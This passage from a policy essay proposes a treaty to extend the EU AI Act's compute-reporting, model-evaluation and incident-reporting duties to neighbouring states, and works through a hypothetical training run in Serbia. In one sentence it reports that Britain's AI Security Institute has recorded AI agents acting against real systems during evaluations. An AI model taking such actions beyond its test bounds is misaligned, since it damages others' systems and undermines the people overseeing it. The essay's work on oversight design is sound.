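|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the list | Article 52 of the AI Act, plus a new reporting duty for data centres | Articles 55 and 92, with the 2026 regulation on access | Article 55, with the Code of Practice's deadlines made binding |
| National body | Energy or communications regulator | A small office that can obtain entry and secure premises | A contact point that answers day and night |
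| Central body | A register of large training runs | One shared team of evaluators | A duty desk and a shared database |
| What crosses borders | Customer, number of chips, dates | Findings, but not model weights | Warnings within hours, full reports later |
| Weakest link | Telling training apart from other uses of the chips | Too few experts | A developer that stays silent |

### Compute: what a data centre can report

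Article 52 relies on developers to tell the regulator about their own training runs, so a company could hide one by not reporting it. The treaty would therefore need a second source of information. The obvious one is the data centre's operator, who knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long.

The operator can use those two figures to calculate the most computing the customer could have done. 10,000 good chips running at top speed could reach 10^25 operations in about twelve days. The treaty could make operators report any rental whose maximum passes that number of operations, without asking what the customer is running.

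This rule would produce many false alarms. A company that uses 10,000 chips to answer chatbot users would pass the limit every twelve days without training anything. Belfield suggests giving auditors anonymised reports of how customers use the chips. He also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported run. Scher and colleagues expect reliable checks to need inspectors with continuous physical access at first. A treaty among friendly neighbours could reasonably start with records and send inspectors only when the records are inconsistent.

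The central register matters because developers can split a run between countries. If a company rented 5,000 chips in Serbia and another 5,000 in Moldova, each regulator would see only half of the run. The register could link the two halves only if it included customers' names, which data centres treat as commercial secrets. It would also need to record who owned the customers, because a developer could otherwise rent through several shell companies.

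*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes between what domestic regulators and international verification bodies need from checks built into chips. A treaty community falls between the two. Its national regulators can give orders to data centres, and its members have much less reason to suspect one another than the United States and China do. So it could probably begin without special hardware.

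### Evaluation: one team and no spare copies

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A dozen small states could not each hire a good evaluation team from a group that size, especially at civil service salaries. They need a shared team. Each state's national office should do what outsiders can't, such as obtaining a court order or finding a secure room.

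The team should test the model on the company's own premises, because a second copy of the weights gives thieves a second target. When Belfield wrote in 2024, none of the companies met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, the level that would probably stop a criminal gang. They may have improved since, but a new regulator would have to build its security from nothing. To test on the company's premises, the evaluators would need the same power the EU has to have logging switched off.

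Neighbouring governments don't need the model weights. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a central technical body may run tests and give governments a summary, but no government gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. For less sensitive material, a treaty could borrow from the Paris Declaration, whose signatories agreed to publish their findings in a standard format and create a shared repository, which could include testing tools and stress-test results. A regulator in Chișinău could learn a good deal from this material before it had any contact with a frontier developer.

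The tests also carry risks. Britain's AI Security Institute has recorded AI agents acting against real systems during evaluations, so a test in Belgrade could damage a company's network in Budapest. The treaty should specify who pays for such damage and whom the evaluators must warn.

Finding enough experts would remain the hardest part. The AI Office is the obvious host for the shared team, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of EU enforcement. If the office can't keep up with the models on the EU market, it would probably leave the neighbours' models until last. The treaty would have to fund extra evaluators as well as name the body that employs them.

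### Incidents: reports in days, breaches in years

The Code of Practice gives developers two to fifteen days to file a first report. If the report then had to go through a national ministry and Brussels before reaching the other states, each office could easily add a few days. Developers should send the same report to the national contact point and the central desk at the same time. The desk could then send the affected states a short warning within hours and the details later.

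Governments will also have questions for one another, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets suitable deadlines for answering them. A government must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's Executive Council orders an inspection, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues concede in their commentary that even five days may be too long for AI.

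No Energy Community procedure moves that fast. Waiting almost two years for a breach decision might be tolerable when a state is slow to legislate, but a live incident needs a separate procedure. The central body could order a company to restrict a model for, say, ten days, and a court could review the order afterwards. This would be a serious transfer of power, and a government that rejected it would need to be able to issue the same order itself, including at night and on weekends.

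Reports are hard to combine if countries define incidents differently. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the AI Act with California's frontier AI law, which found that the two laws use different categories of harm. It also found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Aviation reporting systems collect this kind of information. A treaty that only listed Article 55 would leave it out, so drafters who wanted it would have to write the rule themselves.

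The information must also flow in both directions. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Serbia has no right to see the answers, although Serbians use these companies' models. Changing this would require the EU to accept a duty of its own to pass on warnings.

None of this helps if a developer hides an incident and nobody else has the logs. The developer's employees are then the most likely source of information. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration committed to offering whistleblowers secure channels, and Scher and colleagues also propose offering asylum to those at risk and cancelling any contract term that stops people from speaking. For a small treaty, the most practical step would be to let an employee in any member state write directly to the central desk, because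 in a country with only one large AI company, the national regulator may be too close to it.

### A training run in Serbia

A company training a model on 10,000 chips in a Serbian data centre would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Each chip would perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10^18 a second, so the run would take 2.5 million seconds. At the 2025 chip price that Scher and colleagues use, the chips would cost a little over $300 million.

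The company starts selling the model in Serbia and Türkiye on day 90 and blocks customers in the EU. On day 200, thieves copy the weights. The last two columns of the table assume that Serbia has joined the treaty in question, that the treaty lists the frontier duties, with "the Union" adapted to include Serbia, and that Serbian law is ready.

| Day | Event | AI Act alone | Energy Community-type treaty | EEA-type treaty |
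|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Training passes 10^25 | No duty to notify | Serbian regulator must have notice by day 43 | Surveillance body must have notice by day 43 |
| 90 | Sales begin | No right to test the model | Serbian regulator can demand access | Surveillance body can demand access, using an AI Office draft |
| 200 | Theft of the weights | No duty to report | First report due by day 205 | First report due by day 205 |
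| Any | Company stays silent | No penalty | Serbian regulator can fine the company | Surveillance body can fine the company |

Day 43 is the latest possible date for the notification, because the two weeks start when the company knows it will pass the threshold. A company that has booked 10,000 chips for a month or more probably knows this before training starts. The reporting date of day 205 assumes that the treaty turns the Code's five-day deadline into law.

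Under the AI Act alone, the Commission might never learn that the model exists. If a German firm built the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission would be questioning a firm that hadn't trained it. The company also has no European customers, whose commercial pressure can sometimes achieve what the law doesn't. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in four African countries, describes how such customers may demand evidence of good AI governance in their contracts.

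An Energy Community-type treaty would work well in this case if the Serbian regulator did its job. Because data centres would have a duty to report, the regulator would learn by about day 12 that a customer could be approaching the threshold, and it could ask questions while training was still under way. But if Serbia had not passed the law, the other parties could act only against Serbia. The ministers' decision on Ukraine came 718 days after the deadline for its electricity laws. At that pace, the ministers would find Serbia in breach almost a year and a half after the theft, and the company would owe nothing.

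The EEA-type treaty works better when a national regulator is weak or unwilling, because the surveillance body can act against the company directly. That body would still need time to hear the company and consider the AI Office's draft, so a fine would take months, though probably not years.

The greater risk with an EEA-type treaty is that the law would not be in force when the company started training. By November 2026, the AI Act's entry into the EEA had been pending for almost 29 months. The cluster in Serbia could have completed about thirty training runs of this size in that time.

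Neither treaty would cover the model if the company sold it only in Türkiye or let only its own staff use it. The AI Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and adapting "the Union" to include Serbia only enlarges that market. To close the gap, the treaty would have to apply the duties to anyone who trains such a model on a party's territory. The EU doesn't do this itself. A French company could train a model in France, sell it only in Brazil and have no obligations to the Commission. Serbia could fairly refuse a stricter rule than France has, so the EU would need to either change its own law first or accept the same rule in the treaty.

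### The leading developers are in the United States and China

A treaty between the EU and its neighbours would include none of the countries where companies build the most capable models. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that regards control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that other countries should concentrate on how people use the models. Recent events support him. President Trump has called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", although Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance.

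No treaty with Serbia or Norway can stop a dangerous training run in California, so the objection is correct about development. But a company from any country can rent chips in Serbia, and an attack that uses an American model can hit a Serbian power grid. Schwab and colleagues reply to sceptics that countries without frontier developers can build the practical systems that support agreements, even if they can't write treaties that constrain the leading laboratories. A shared incident desk would be useful from its first day, whoever built the model, while the compute register might have almost nothing to record for years. If the parties can set up only one of the three at first, they should choose incident reporting.

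### Thresholds go out of date faster than treaties

Compute thresholds already differ widely. The EU uses 10^25 operations and California uses 10^26, while Scher and colleagues would ban anything above 10^24. The cluster in Serbia would reach the lowest threshold in about three days and the highest in about 290. Any threshold also becomes outdated quickly, because better algorithms and data let companies build a more capable model with the same amount of computing. A threshold that captures only frontier models today may later capture ordinary ones, and it may also miss a dangerous model that needs less computing.

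Treaties can make a compute threshold easier to update by keeping the number out of their main text. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can change definitions and methods unless the Executive Council vetoes the change, while a change to the treaty's purposes needs a formal amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an easier procedure for technical changes.

A treaty community could give the EU's neighbours the same three months to object to a new threshold that the European Parliament and the Council normally have. The new figure would then take effect on the same day everywhere except in states that objected, which would keep the old figure while the parties talked. Norway's parliament might accept this more easily than an automatic update, because Norway could still object.

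This answers the objection for numbers, but it would not help with a new kind of duty, such as a rule on AI systems that do AI research. Governments would have to negotiate that in the usual way, which the record suggests would take years.

### National security lies outside these treaties

The EEA Agreement leaves out security policy, and the AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry in a neighbouring state could train a model of any size without telling anyone. The line between civilian and security uses is also hard to draw for commercial models. According to Хартия'97, Anthropic reported theoretical weaknesses in encryption in late 2026. If a company in a treaty state found something similar, its government might classify the finding before it reached the incident desk.

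A partial solution is to require less disclosure. A government could tell its neighbours that a serious incident had occurred, what kind of systems were at risk and what precautions to take, without explaining how the attack worked. It could also tell the register how many chips it had set aside for security work, so that the remaining figures still made sense. Both rules would make it slightly harder to use "national security" as cover for a commercial project.

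However, they would not reveal a secret project. Scher and colleagues would rely on satellites and other intelligence to find one, and they expect the United States and China to run their own checks. Most of the EU's neighbours don't have comparable intelligence capabilities. A treaty community is a way to supervise companies, but governments that fear each other's secret military models need a different kind of agreement.

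### Companies can move

Moving to another country takes some time if a company has to build a data centre there. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest current plan for one that uses a gigawatt of power is a year. If the company can rent spare chips in another country instead, it can copy its data and software there and start again within days or weeks.

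The duties seem to cost too little to justify this for most companies, since a notification costs little compared with $300 million of chips. Giving access to model weights is a more serious burden, and a company with something to hide would pay a lot to avoid it.

The treaty could make its duties harder to avoid by applying them to any company that has its headquarters, trains its model or sells it in the treaty area. A company would then have to move all three elsewhere to escape them. Scher and colleagues apply similar logic to banned research. If a company in one country employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, each state would have to stop the part on its own territory. Belfield's limits on chip imports would also leave companies few places to move, but they depend on American cooperation.

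Treaty members may be a bigger problem than outsiders. A poor member that wants data centres could promise developers lenient inspections without openly breaking the treaty. The Energy Community's implementation scores show how unevenly states can implement the same obligations. The central body would therefore need the right to inspect data centres itself, without an invitation.

### Leaving the treaty

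Most of the earlier weapons and environmental agreements that Finke reviewed let a state withdraw after a notice period. The period is three months in the Biological Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a year in the Paris Agreement. For an agreement that limits AI training, Finke recommends four months, because if a country outside the agreement can build a frontier data centre in that time, members need to be free to respond before it overtakes them. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 treaties covered by an earlier study.

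Scher and colleagues choose a twelve-month withdrawal period because they see withdrawal as the danger. During that year, a departing state would have to remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable while the other parties supervise.

A treaty on the three frontier duties doesn't limit training, so its members would not fall behind by staying in. Finke's reason for a short notice period is therefore weak here, and twelve months, as in the EEA, seems better than the Energy Community's six. Removing the chips of a member that withdraws would be out of proportion for a treaty about reports and tests, but two narrower conditions would make sense. Models that a company trained before the withdrawal should remain subject to incident reporting for as long as people use them, and officials who have seen confidential findings should have to keep them secret permanently.

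No treaty clause can make a determined government comply. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many states still don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. A country that leaves an AI treaty should therefore lose something it wants, such as access to shared computers, when the notice period ends.

Finke also proposes that the agreement should end after five years unless the parties agree on conditions for relaxing it or extend it by two more years. The Energy Community's members must vote every ten years or so to keep it going, but AI changes too fast for that interval. A review every three years, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would suit an AI treaty community better. The treaty should continue unless the parties decide to end it, because otherwise a single government could threaten to let it expire.

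### Whether a bloc other than the EU could lead

To lead a treaty community, a bloc needs binding law that others can adopt, something valuable to offer them, and enough staff to supervise the arrangement. The EU has the law and much of what it would need to offer, but it is short of staff. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026) also calls for the EU to lead, but at the head of a new organisation for preventing catastrophes.

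The United States can offer the strongest reward because it controls the supply of advanced chips. Belfield imagines it leading a joint project with its allies to train frontier models in secure facilities. However, the United States appears to have no federal law that imposes the three duties on private developers, so its partners would have nothing to adopt. When Belfield wrote, an executive order required companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If US policy changed, an American-led treaty would be possible and would reach the companies that matter most.

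Countries without frontier developers could also act together. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement among them that could start without the superpowers. The group would be large if it included every country that signed the September 2026 appeal, from Singapore to Kenya. But these countries have no common law on frontier models and no shared court, and the United States could pressure them one at a time by offering or withholding chips.

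The Council of Europe already has a treaty on AI and a wide membership. The Berlin think tank GPPi (2026) thinks the treaty's success depends on the design of its institutions and on winning support from states beyond the Council's usual circle. The Council's members could add a protocol with duties on compute, evaluation and incident reporting, which would let Britain and Switzerland join without accepting EU law as such. The protocol would need its own body to monitor compliance, and getting so many governments to agree would probably weaken the rules.

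Britain could add the most to an EU-led arrangement. It has a respected team of evaluators but no law that compels developers to cooperate with them. The EU has such a law but too few people to apply it. A treaty that let British experts carry out some of the tests would ease the shortage of evaluators sooner than training new ones in a dozen countries.
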